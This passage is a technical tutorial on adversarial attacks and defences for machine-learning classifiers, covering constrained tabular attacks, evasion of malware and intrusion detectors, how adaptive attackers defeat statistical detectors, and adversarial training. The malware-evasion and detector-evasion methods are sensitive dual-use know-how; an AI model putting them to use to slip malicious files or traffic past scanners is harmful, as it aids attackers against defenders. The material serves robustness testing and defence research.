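One way to obey the rules is to turn each into a penalty. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) converts "a must not exceed b" into max(0, a − b). A record with 16 open accounts but only 15 accounts in total gets a penalty of 1, and a valid record gets 0. The paper's first attack, C-PGD, subtracts the penalties from the loss that PGD tries to raise. After each step, it also repairs the sample to satisfy rules that have no usable gradient.

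Their second attack, MoEvA2, uses a genetic algorithm and needs only the model's scores:

1. Make many copies of the original record, which is valid to begin with.
2. Combine pairs of copies and randomly alter the fields that the attacker controls.
3. Rate every new record by the model's score, its distance from the original and its total penalty.
4. Keep the records with the best trade-offs and return to step 2.

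Simonetto and colleagues used 4,000 Lending Club loans to test both attacks on a neural network. They also tried plain PGD, both alone and followed by a mathematical solver that searched for a valid record near each PGD result.

| Attack | Fooled the model, rules ignored | Fooled the model with a valid record |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.20% | 0% |
| PGD, then solver | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 22.03% | 9.85% |
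| MoEvA2 | 99.90% | 97.48% |

A team that ran only PGD and discarded the invalid results would have concluded that the model was perfectly robust. Using a solver to repair the invalid records didn't help, because either the repaired records no longer fooled the model or the solver found no valid record within the budget.

A2PM takes its rules from data, so the team doesn't have to write them by hand. As Dyrmishi and colleagues describe it, the method keeps a running record of the usual interval for each numerical field and of the combinations of categories that occur together. It then moves numbers within those intervals and swaps in whole combinations it has already seen. However, the data may lack a rare combination that an attacker could legitimately use, and a field's usual interval doesn't show who controls the field.

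### URET's search over permitted changes

URET, IBM's toolkit for structured inputs, starts from a list of permitted changes and can work on the real object. Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *URET*, treat the attack as a search through a network of possible inputs, in which each link is one change:

1. The tester lists the permitted changes and any dependencies, such as a function that recalculates the instalment.
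2. URET ranks the changes available from the current input. The most thorough method tries each one and scores the result by the model's loss.
3. It keeps the best few results and repeats the process from each of them.
4. It stops when the model's answer changes or when it has used up the allowed number of changes.

Faster ranking methods estimate which change will help, using either a lookup table of earlier results or a trained model. The thorough method fooled a gradient-boosted mortgage classifier on 58% of applications, while the lookup table fooled it on 26%.

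Across five mortgage classifiers, the thorough method succeeded on 58% to 100% of applications, usually with a single change. A toolkit enforces only the rules its user writes, and the seven fields this method could change included age, gender and race. The figures show how sensitive the models were to those fields, which matters for fairness, but they don't measure what an applicant could do.

Eykholt and colleagues also compared two ways of using URET to attack a classifier that detects domain names generated by malware. The thorough method succeeded 85% of the time when URET edited the names directly and followed the model's loss. Success fell to 56% when URET instead tried to match feature vectors that PGD had produced, probably because some of those vectors matched no possible name.

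### TabularBench and the benchmark that followed it

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) compared more than 200 models built by combining five neural-network designs with different training methods. They found only five public datasets that came from real applications and had usable rules between fields. Their attack first runs a fast, improved version of C-PGD, then uses the genetic search on the records where that fails.

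The attack targets only the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans. An invalid record counts as a failed attack. The table shows the share of records in that class that one design, TabTransformer, labelled correctly.

| Task | No attack, standard training | Under attack, standard training | Under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
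| Loans | 69.5% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| Malware | 95.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Phishing addresses | 93.6% | 8.9% | 56.7% |
| Survival in intensive care | 75.5% | 45.9% | 65.1% |

Testing the phishing model with an attack that ignored the rules also overstated its robustness. The model labelled 82.5% of phishing addresses correctly under that attack, but only 8.9% when the attack took the rules into account. The high malware scores may reflect these particular networks and attack budgets rather than the task, since MoEvA2 fooled a random forest on 39.3% of malware samples from a similar dataset in the 2021 study.

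Scoring only one class has a drawback, since a model that flagged everything would get 100%. After adversarial training, a design called TabNet still caught 91.8% of phishing addresses under attack, one of the best results for that task. But its ordinary accuracy on both classes was only 70%, so it flagged about 59% of legitimate addresses. Precision therefore also matters when choosing a model from the leaderboard.

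In a later benchmark, *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran a gradient attack on the same neural network for Lending Club loans with the same budget, changing only how the test handled the rules. The counts are averages over three runs.

| Treatment of the rules | Valid records that changed the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Attack freely, then discard invalid records | 3.7 |
| Recalculate the instalment after every step | 2,071.0 |
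| Recalculate, and freeze fields the borrower can't change | 2,832.3 |

Freezing fields helped the attacker because more of the altered records stayed valid. The last two attacks changed the model's answer on almost the same number of records, about 2,830. With the fields free, only 73% of those records were valid, probably because the attack broke other rules as it altered the fields.

On a dataset of online payments, freezing fields had the opposite effect and cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues explain that the useful signals were mostly in fields that a fraudster can't change. The list of who controls each field is therefore also useful for designing models, because a model that relies on such fields is harder to evade.

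FraudBench counts any changed answer, including a good loan that the model now rejects, which no applicant would want. It also limits changes in standardised units, so the counts don't show how much money an attack would cost. A lender should count only changes in the applicant's favour and should set limits in dollars where it can.

### Text that keeps its meaning

TextAttack builds every attack from four parts, which a film review can illustrate. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "The film is dull" as negative.

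1. The goal defines success. Here, the label must change to positive.
2. The transformation proposes edits, such as replacing a word with one that a language model or word list treats as similar.
3. The constraints reject bad edits, for example those that change the part of speech or lower a sentence-similarity score too far.
4. The search decides which edits to try. It might delete each word in turn to see which matters most to the model, then start with that word.

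A tester can replace one part of an attack and keep the others, which makes it easy to see how much of the attack's success depends on loose constraints. For example, an attack could replace "dull" with "matte", which is a fair synonym when describing paint. "The film is matte" might well fool the classifier, but it is no longer a negative review.

Published attacks have had problems of this kind. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris et al., 2020) sorts the constraints into meaning, grammar, edit distance and whether a reader would become suspicious. It shows film reviews altered by TextFooler, a well-known word-replacement attack, that break such constraints but still counted as successful attacks on the language model BERT.

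Morris and colleagues also criticise how some earlier studies asked people to judge the results. Raters may call two sentences "similar" because only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. They recommend asking raters directly whether the changes preserve the original meaning, and accepting a sample only if its average rating reaches a threshold set beforehand.

### Program files that still run

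SecML-Malware edits Windows programs in ways meant to preserve their behaviour. Such edits include adding content that the program never uses and altering descriptive parts of the file that the operating system ignores when it runs the program. The attack searches for the edits that lower the detector's score most. Its budget limits the number of edits or the amount of added content, because the distance between bytes is a poor measure of how much a program has changed.

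URET can work with similar edits. Eykholt and colleagues started with 93 malware files that a classifier detected, and produced 38 altered files that it missed. They submitted the altered files to VirusTotal, which runs dozens of commercial scanners. The scanners' average detection rate was 58%, compared with 82% for the original files. The search did not use these scanners, so some of the edits transferred to them, though 38 files is a small sample.

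### Checks before a sample enters the dataset

An attack designed to follow the validity rules can still return invalid samples because of rounding, bugs or a missing rule. The team should therefore convert every sample back to its original form and check it again with separate code.

For tables, the rules first need testing on real, unaltered records, which should all pass. If many fail, the rules are wrong. The checker then confirms that fixed fields match the original exactly, recalculates derived fields with the service's own code, and checks how categories are encoded. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, reject a one-hot category with no active value, with several, or with a value other than 0 or 1. However, some encodings deliberately leave out one category, so all zeros can be valid. The last step, as with converted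 pictures, is to run the model again on the finished record.

For programs, the team should run the original and altered files in an isolated environment with the same inputs and compare what they do. As Pierazzi and colleagues note, no general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so the comparison is only as reliable as the tests. Malware may also behave differently when it detects a test environment. If the original shows no malicious activity there, a match with the altered file is not evidence that the alteration preserved that activity.

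For text, several people should rate each sample, or a random selection if there are too many. Besides answering the question about meaning, they should label the altered text without seeing the original or the model's answer. If they don't choose the original label, the sample doesn't belong in the dataset under that label.

The team should remove duplicates last, because rounding can make two different samples identical. It should also put all samples made from the same original in either the training data or the test data, not both. Otherwise the model will be tested on near-copies of its training samples.

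Each step changes the numbers the team reports. Suppose the team runs two attacks on 500 loan applications and gets 320 altered records that fool the model. The rule check removes 90, and another 20 no longer fool the model after rounding. Of the remaining 210, 30 are duplicates, which leaves 180 samples for the dataset. If those samples come from 150 different applications, the attack success rate is 150 out of 500, or 30%. Dividing the original 320 records by 500 would have given 64%.

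## What feature statistics of an adversarial dataset show

Besides the attack success rate, a team can use an adversarial dataset to measure what the attacks changed in each input, how much they had to change it, and which classes the model confused. Baidu calls these measurements feature statistics. Teams can use them to find invalid samples, locate weak features and classes, and build detectors that try to recognise adversarial samples as they reach a service.

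The statistics describe only the attacks that the team ran. A different attacker may change other features, so each statistic should be reported with the name and settings of its attack.

### What to store and compute

For every attempt, the team should store:

- the original input and the altered version, in the service's own units
- the attack, its settings and budget, and the toolkit version
- the correct label, the model's answers before and after, and the target label if there was one
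- the scores for every class, before and after
- the activations of the model's last hidden layer, before and after
- the segment that the input belongs to, such as a product or a country

This includes failed attempts, because without them no success rate has a denominator.

This example uses invented figures for the 180 loan records at the end of the previous section. For each field, the team counts how often the attacks changed it and measures by how much, dividing the change by the field's normal spread so that dollars and months are comparable. Suppose the attacks changed the loan amount in 126 records and the stated income in 54. The monthly instalment depends on the loan amount, so it would also be among the most changed fields, even though applicants don't set it.

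A field that changes often may not be the one that fooled the model. To check, the team can restore one field at a time to its original value, recalculate the instalment and run the model again. If restoring the income corrects the model's answer in 50 of the 54 records, while restoring the amount does so in only 20 of 126, income is the more serious weakness.

Statistics on how much each feature changed are useless for some attacks. The fast gradient sign method moves nearly every feature by the full budget, so the average change is about the same size for every feature, whatever the model has learned. The statistics are more informative for minimum-change attacks such as Carlini–Wagner.

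Success rates by segment should again be calculated from applications, not samples. If the attacks succeeded on 90 of the 200 five-year loans (45%) and 60 of the 300 three-year loans (20%), the 95% margins of error would be about 7 and 5 percentage points, so chance would be unlikely to explain the gap.

The team should also plot the sizes of the successful changes, since an average can hide two groups. A cluster near zero may come from applications already close to the model's threshold or from a mistake in the units.

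### Finding invalid samples with AURORA

Silva and colleagues built AURORA, an open-source tool that attacks tabular models and reports such statistics. They tested it on an intrusion detector made with CatBoost, which combines decision trees as XGBoost does. The detector sorts network connections into normal traffic and three classes of attack. It uses four features: bytes sent, longest gap between packets, protocol and connection state. It was 99.3% accurate on 1,000 random test samples.

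HopSkipJump, the label-only attack, changed 81.8% of the model's answers, but that figure is worthless because the attack produced invalid values for the connection state. The state is one-hot encoded, so its columns should contain only 0s and 1s and add up to 1,000 in total. After the attack, the columns contained values as high as 247,739, and each averaged more than 700. A table of minimums, maximums and sums is enough to reveal such a failure.

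AURORA reduces the weight of samples like these. It measures the distance between the original and altered records and compares it with a threshold T:

T = 2 × (number of categorical features) + sum of the numerical features' medians

Moving from one category to another changes two columns, a 1 to a 0 and a 0 to a 1, which explains the factor of 2. With two categorical features and small scaled medians, T was 4.03. Samples within the threshold count in full. When the distance exceeds T by an amount x that is larger than T itself, the weight is:

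weight = T / (20 × (x − T/2))

The unconstrained attack had a distance of 147.22, so x was 143.19 and the weight was about 0.0014. Multiplying 81.8% by this weight gives 0.12%. Silva and colleagues also ran a version of HopSkipJump that rounded whole-number fields and kept one state per connection. This version changed 42.9% of the answers and stayed within the threshold, so AURORA did not change that figure.

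### How the wrong attacks produce a high score

AURORA summarizes its results as a score from 0 to 100, which is 100 minus the average of three percentages. For the worst-case score, it uses the highest value of each percentage across all the attacks.

| Component | Attacks adapted to tables | Unconstrained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted success, after the distance adjustment | 84.53% | 0.14% |
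| Changed answers, after the distance adjustment | 89.20% | 0.12% |
| Relative loss of accuracy, unadjusted | 88.62% | 81.07% |
| Worst-case score | 13 | 73 |

For the adapted attacks, the mean is 87.45, which leaves a score of 12.55, rounded to 13, and AURORA labels this "not robust". The three highest values all came from A2PM, the method that learns valid ranges and combinations from data. For the unconstrained attacks, the mean is 27.11 and the score is 73, which AURORA labels "robust".

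The unconstrained attacks produced almost no valid samples, so the score of 73 gives almost no evidence about the model. The score is high because of the formula. When the first two components are close to zero, the result can't fall below about 67, even if the attacks destroy the model's accuracy. A team that had run only these attacks could easily conclude from the 73 that the model was ready to deploy. Silva and colleagues warn against treating it as an absolute evaluation. Reports should therefore give the share of valid samples beside any such score, and treat a test with few of them as incomplete.

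AURORA also reports a standard score, which averages over all the attacks and was 65 for the adapted ones. One of those attacks estimates gradients from tiny changes and found no adversarial samples, probably because a tree's output is flat between its thresholds. Including that failure raised the average, although a real attacker would use a method that works.

The score of 13 may be too harsh, because AURORA checks that each connection has one protocol and one state, but not whether an intruder could produce that combination and still carry out the attack. Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between features to future work.

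### Locating weak classes

A class-to-class table shows which classes the model assigns to altered inputs from each original class. The counts below come from the Boundary Attack, restricted to valid categories, on the same 1,000 connections. Silva and colleagues caption both their tables "untargeted", but the 90 successes in the second match the 12.21% they report for the targeted version.

| Model's answer before the attack | Connections | Changed by untargeted attack | Changed to "normal" by untargeted attack | Changed to "normal" by targeted attack |
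|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 263 | 14 | n/a | n/a |
| Attack class 1 | 260 | 15 | 1 | 33 |
| Attack class 2 | 428 | 50 | 48 | 49 |
| Attack class 3 | 49 | 15 | 10 | 8 |

The untargeted attack changed the model's answer for 94 connections, or 9.4%. Of these, 14 changed from normal to flagged, and 21 moved from one attack class to another. An intruder gains only from the remaining 59, which changed from flagged to normal. These are 8% of the 737 connections that the model had flagged at first.

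Class 1 looks almost safe under the untargeted attack, in which only one of 260 samples escaped detection. The targeted attack, which used the same algorithm under the same restrictions, got 33 through. A2PM got 84.53% of all flagged connections labelled as normal, so neither attack comes close to the worst case. A team that ranked its classes by the untargeted results would have focused on class 2 and neglected class 1.

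Comparisons between original and altered samples should also use shares rather than counts when the totals differ. The state "RST", a reset connection, appeared in 371 of the 1,000 original samples and in 257 of the roughly 430 successful samples from the restricted HopSkipJump. Its share therefore rose from 37% to about 60%. Either the attack moved connections into that state, or it succeeded more often on connections already in it. Comparing the successful samples with their stored originals would show which explanation is right.

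### Why a weak feature can still be useful

A team can remove the features that attacks exploit, but this can make the model less accurate because some of those features help predict the correct class. Ilyas and colleagues formalize this for a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature is useful if its value, multiplied by the correct label, is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make to each input.

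Suppose one feature averages 1.0 and another 0.1, and the attacker can shift either by 0.3. The attacker can lower the first to 0.7, which still indicates the right class, and the second to −0.2, which indicates the wrong one. The second feature is useful but non-robust, and ordinary training relies on it because it improves accuracy.

The relabelling experiment from the first section tests whether real images contain such features. In its strictest version, every image of a class got the same wrong label, so all cats were labelled "deer". A network that learned from the features people can see would therefore mislabel real cats. The network trained on this dataset still labelled 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. When the wrong label was chosen at random for each image, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training.

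*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) offers another explanation for part of this result. With random labels, an attack can add a faint trace of visible features to the image, and the new network may learn from this leakage. A simple classifier restricted to ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on the random-label data, well above guessing. It reached only 6.81% on the fixed-label data, so leakage doesn't explain the result of that stricter experiment.

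Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial samples that contain no such features. The attack pushed an image towards a wrong label on one network while keeping ten similar networks correct. It fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the samples transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network trained on these samples and their wrong labels classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly.

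The original researchers accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that such samples exist and say they never claimed otherwise. They argue that fixing bugs won't remove adversarial samples as long as models also depend on useful but fragile features. The two results are compatible, and Nakkiran's adds evidence for the link between transfer and useful features.

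*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful non-robust features are. It argues that a truly useful feature should also support other kinds of learning, such as training without labels, and that non-robust features do not. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects non-robust features with the superposition account of Gorton and Lewis. A model that drops its non-robust features has fewer features to represent, so the remaining ones interfere with each other less.

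Testers can estimate how many of the adversarial changes in their own dataset exploit bugs in one model's weights and how many alter features that retrained copies of the model also use. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked model from different random starts and measured how far each adversarial change moved the copies' average output. A small movement indicates a bug, while a large one indicates a change to shared features. On a standard CIFAR-10 model, weak attacks often exploited bugs, but stronger ones mostly exploited shared features, so the proportion depends on the attack's budget as well as the model. Retraining from a new random start may remove the bugs but is unlikely to remove a weakness that all the copies share.

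Before dropping a weak feature, the team should train a version of the model without it and compare both clean and robust accuracy. Making a face-recognition model more robust may also expose more about the people in its training data. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied attacks that reconstruct recognisable faces from a model's weights. When they trained a network to rely more on non-robust features, successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the network became more vulnerable to adversarial samples.

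### How statistical detectors work

If adversarial samples differ from ordinary inputs in some measurable way, a service could reject them without having to classify them correctly. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, looked for such a difference with a two-sample test, which estimates whether two batches of data come from the same source:

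1. Take a batch of known clean inputs and a batch of suspicious ones, and calculate a distance between them. Grosse and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest gap between the two batches' averages over a family of functions.
2. Mix the two batches, split them at random and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times.
3. Count how often a random split gives a distance at least as large as the original one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, conclude that the batches differ.

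On handwritten digits, the test succeeded in all 200 trials with 50 samples from the fast gradient sign method. It required 100 samples for an attack that changes only a few pixels, and 500 weren't enough for an attack on a decision tree that changed about one pixel per image.

The test can't tell whether an individual input is adversarial, and it detects any difference, harmful or not. Blurring the digits produced a larger distance (1.02) than the strongest gradient attack in the study (0.60). The test could therefore flag a batch of slightly unfocused photographs.

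To judge inputs one by one, Grosse and colleagues added an extra "outlier" class to the model and trained it to put adversarial samples there. Other detectors use the stored activations:

- Density estimates compare an input's activations with those of training examples that have the same label. An input far from all of them is suspicious.
- Local dimension measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the radius brings in four times as many neighbours, the dimension is 2, and if it brings in eight times as many, it is 3. Detectors look for unusually high values.

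Feature squeezing, one of the defences AdvBox lists, simplifies the input. To detect adversarial samples, it runs the model on both the original and a simplified copy and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. Suppose the copy has 8 brightness levels instead of 256, so each level covers 32 original levels. A change from 130 to 138 disappears because both values fall between 128 and 159. A change from 126 to 134 crosses the boundary at 128 and becomes a full level, so an attacker who knows the boundaries can choose changes that survive.

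### Why informed attackers evade detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten detectors they tested. Six performed much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attack that was stronger than the original one but not designed to evade the detector. One of the six, the two-sample test, failed to detect 100 altered digits and, on CIFAR-10, a batch of 10,000 altered images.

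The density estimate failed on CIFAR-10 because, in 80% of cases, the adversarial sample looked more typical of its new class than the original had looked of its own. The detector worked on digits until Carlini and Wagner added its score to the attack's loss. The attack then evaded it, although the average change grew from 2.05 to 3.81 in l2 distance and began to be noticeable.

The outlier class caught 98.5% of samples from an attacker who didn't know about it, but none from an attacker who did, whose changes were only about 10% larger on average. The strongest of the ten detectors switched off random parts of the network and checked whether its answers stayed consistent. It still detected 60% of the samples from the first adaptive attack, but a better loss function raised the attack's success rate to 98%. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times larger, but people still couldn't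 see them.

One detector identified adversarial digits by how they differed from clean ones in the directions where the data varies least. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to a quirk of the dataset, in which the images' borders are almost always pure black before an attack but not after. The difference did not appear on CIFAR-10, and an attacker could avoid it on digits by leaving the border unchanged. Any striking figure in a team's own statistics is therefore worth checking on a second dataset.

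### Tramèr's argument that detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detection might still be the easier task, and better detectors might yet succeed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a reason to doubt it. The paper proves that anyone with a detector that works up to a budget ε can build a classifier that works up to ε/2. Suppose the detector is reliable up to 8/255 and the attacker has altered a picture by 4/255:

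1. Run the detector. If it accepts the picture, use its label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search everything within 4/255 of it for a version that the detector accepts.
3. Use the label of that version.

The search must find something, because the original picture lies within 4/255 and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original. Within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong label, so the answer is correct.

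Tramèr used this result to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed performance implied a classifier far better than any that existed at the time. The table shows the figures for the kinds of detector described above.

| Detector | Data | Claimed budget | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier in 2021 at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | Digits | l-infinity, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
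| Density estimate | CIFAR-10 | l2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Local dimension | Digits | l2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | l2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

Most tests of these simple methods were not adaptive, so it is much more likely that the tests used weak attacks than that the methods were an unnoticed breakthrough in classification.

The proof doesn't rule out good detectors. The search in step 2 is far too slow to run on a real network, and a slow classifier might be easier to build than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this, because classifier robustness seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing power, but calls it an open question. The proof also still allows detectors to handle twice the perturbation budget that classifiers can, for about the same difficulty.

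### Detectors in 2026

Researchers now test detectors more strictly. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking every detector directly, and *GeoDetect* (2026) includes such attacks. *GeoDetect* applies local dimension and nearest-neighbour distances to models that handle both images and text. In one of its tests, the attacker knows the method and the scoring rule but optimises against a different batch of clean reference images from the one the detector uses. A team relying on this result would have to keep its reference images secret.

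Another useful check is to train a detector on one attack and test it on others. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a detector only on PGD samples, and it still separated clean images from those produced by four other attacks, including AutoAttack. This is good evidence that the detector had not merely learned features specific to PGD, though all four attacks target only the classifier and are not designed to evade the detector.

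Detectors that read activations also depend on the underlying model. *GraphRectify* (2026) points out that replacing the model can change the number of activations and their typical values. The team must then adapt or retrain the detector, so the detector needs retesting after each model update.

### The base-rate problem

A detector that withstands adaptive attacks may still be impractical, because adversarial samples are usually rare. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are adversarial. The detector catches 95% of adversarial inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

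- Correct alarms: 95% of 100 = 95
- False alarms: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are correct: 95 / 10,094 = 0.94%

Fewer than one in 100 alarms comes from an adversarial input. At 30 seconds per alarm, reviewers would spend about 84 hours to find 95 adversarial inputs. If the service blocked every flagged input automatically, it would reject almost 10,000 legitimate ones.

At the same detection rate, half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate were a hundred times lower, about 0.01%. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more attacks. If detection fell to 60% at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the detector would raise 60 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, few enough for a small team to review.

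Many studies don't report the numbers needed for this calculation. The 2026 study of vision-language models gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Readers can't work out from this how many attacks the detector catches at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to report at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms, but that false-alarm rate is still too high for the service in the example.

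The problem is most serious for tools meant for heavy traffic. Baidu's page for the AdvBox family describes AdvDetect in one sentence and gives no method or error rates. A team using it would have to measure the false-alarm rate itself, on far more data than most benchmarks contain. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would flag only one of them on average. A million logged inputs from the service would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

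## Hardening a model by adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model by teaching it to label altered inputs correctly, whereas a detector leaves the model unchanged and tries to stop adversarial samples from reaching it. Adversarial training has outlasted most rival defences. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the competitive models on the RobustBench leaderboard all rely on it.

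### A fixed file or fresh samples

People use "adversarial training" for two different procedures. In the first, a team generates a set of adversarial samples once, adds it to the training data with the correct labels, and trains the model again. In the second, the training code keeps attacking the current model and learning from the new samples. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) calls the first "adversarial retraining" and reserves "adversarial training" for the second. Baidu's advice to harden business models with the datasets that AdvBox generates could easily lead a team to use the first procedure.

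Suppose a classifier answers yes or no from three features. Features A and B are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Feature C is 2 for yes and 0 for no, but it is wrong for one input in ten. An attacker can change every feature by 0.6.

The original model uses only feature A and answers yes when A is above 0.5. The attack lowers A from 1 to 0.4 on yes inputs and raises it from 0 to 0.6 on no inputs. It leaves feature B alone because B has no effect on the answer. The team saves these samples and retrains the model. The new model can get every input right, including all the saved samples, by using B instead of A. A new attack that shifts B by 0.6 then makes it answer wrongly every time.

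If the code attacks the current model in every batch, switching to B doesn't help for long, because later attacks will target B. Only feature C still works under attack, because a change of 0.6 turns a 2 into 1.4 and a 0 into 0.6, which a threshold of 1 still separates. A model that uses only C has a robust accuracy of 90%, but its clean accuracy is also 90%, down from the original model's 100%.

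Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on fresh adversarial samples at a budget of 8/255, then tested it on samples from several sources to measure how much the origin of the samples matters (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*).

| Test pictures | Hardened model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on an undefended copy | 86.0% |
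| PGD, 7 steps, made on a separately trained hardened copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on the model itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, made on the model itself | 45.8% |

Adversarial samples made on the undefended copy barely affected the hardened model. A team that reused those samples to test it would have reported 86% accuracy, but a new attack on the hardened model reduced accuracy to below 46%.

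The same paper also discusses a defence that trains a model on adversarial samples made against other, similar networks. These samples don't adapt to the model as it trains, and Mądry and colleagues say that PGD reliably finds new adversarial samples for the resulting networks.

A fixed file of adversarial samples is still useful for decision trees, which have no useful gradient, and for some realistic attacks that are too slow to run in every batch. The team can then work in rounds, attacking each retrained model afresh and adding the new samples to the file. It should stop only when a fresh attack does no better than the previous one.

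### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues write the goal of adversarial training as a single formula:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- θ is the model's weights, which training can change.
- D is the source of the inputs x and their correct labels y, and E is the average over it. In practice, the training data stand in for D.
- δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, such as up to 8/255 on every pixel.
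- L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, on the altered input x + δ.

The inner maximum is an attack, which searches for the allowed change that causes the highest loss. The outer minimum is training, which searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Suppose the attacker has three options for one picture. One model's losses under them are 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, and another's are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The first model has the lower loss under two of the three, but the second is better by the formula because its worst loss is 0.6 instead of 2.0.

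If the worst loss were low enough for every input, no allowed change could fool the model. Training can't guarantee this, since PGD only approximates the inner maximum. To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. This suggests that gradient attacks are unlikely to find a much higher loss, though it doesn't rule out rare points with higher loss that gradients don't lead to.

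The outer step also needs a justification, because the worst change moves whenever the weights do. By Danskin's theorem, if the functions are smooth, the code can find the worst change, hold it fixed, and update the weights as in ordinary training. Neural networks with common components such as ReLU aren't smooth everywhere, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

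The model also needs enough capacity. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some learned to give every picture the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

### The training loop and its cost

With ten attack steps, the loop looks like this:

```
for each epoch:
    for each batch of inputs x with correct labels y:
        delta = random change within the budget
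        repeat 10 times:
            g = gradient of loss(model(x + delta), y) with respect to delta
            delta = delta + step_size * sign(g)
            clip delta to the budget
            clip x + delta to the valid input range
        update the weights to reduce loss(model(x + delta), y)
    attack the validation inputs afresh and record robust accuracy
    save the weights if this is the best result so far
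```

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. With ten attack steps, a batch therefore needs eleven forward-backward passes instead of one.

The amount of computation rises by somewhat less. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put a ten-step iteration at nine times the computation of an ordinary one, and Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a range of eight to ten times. Each attack step takes roughly a third less computation than an ordinary training pass because it needs the gradient for the input but not for the weights.

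### TRADES and its trade-off weight

Most of the strongest recipes replace the plain loss with TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has two parts:

loss = cross-entropy on x + β · (largest gap between the outputs for x and x + δ)

The first part rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalises the model if an allowed change to the input shifts its predicted probabilities. It measures the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities do not change. The weight β sets how much this stability counts relative to accuracy on unaltered inputs.

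Suppose model A gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9, which drops to 0.6 under attack. Model B gives it 0.8, which drops to 0.7. The cross-entropy on the clean input is 0.105 for A and 0.223 for B, and the KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions is 0.226 for A and 0.026 for B.

| Trade-off weight | Model A's loss | Model B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
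| β = 5 | 1.24 | 0.35 |

Raising the weight favours a steadier model over one that is more confident on ordinary inputs. Huang and colleagues use β = 5 on CIFAR-10 and β = 10 on ImageNet. Those values suit benchmarks with a fixed budget, so a team should try several on its own validation data. TRADES can mask gradients under some settings, as Talluri's review reported, so each candidate also needs the checks for a broken attack.

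### Single-step training and its collapse

Taking one attack step instead of ten reduces computation by cutting the passes per batch from eleven to two. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way in 2014, using the fast gradient sign method and giving ordinary and adversarial samples equal weight in the loss. The classifier's error rate on new adversarial samples from the same method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

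"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports no test of the model with a multi-step attack, and later results suggest that its 17.9% error rate is optimistic. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on single-step samples at large perturbation budgets had no resistance to PGD. The single-step attack produces such a narrow range of samples that the network can learn to recognise them. At small budgets the loss is closer to linear, so one step finds nearly the same samples as PGD and single-step training is more reasonable.

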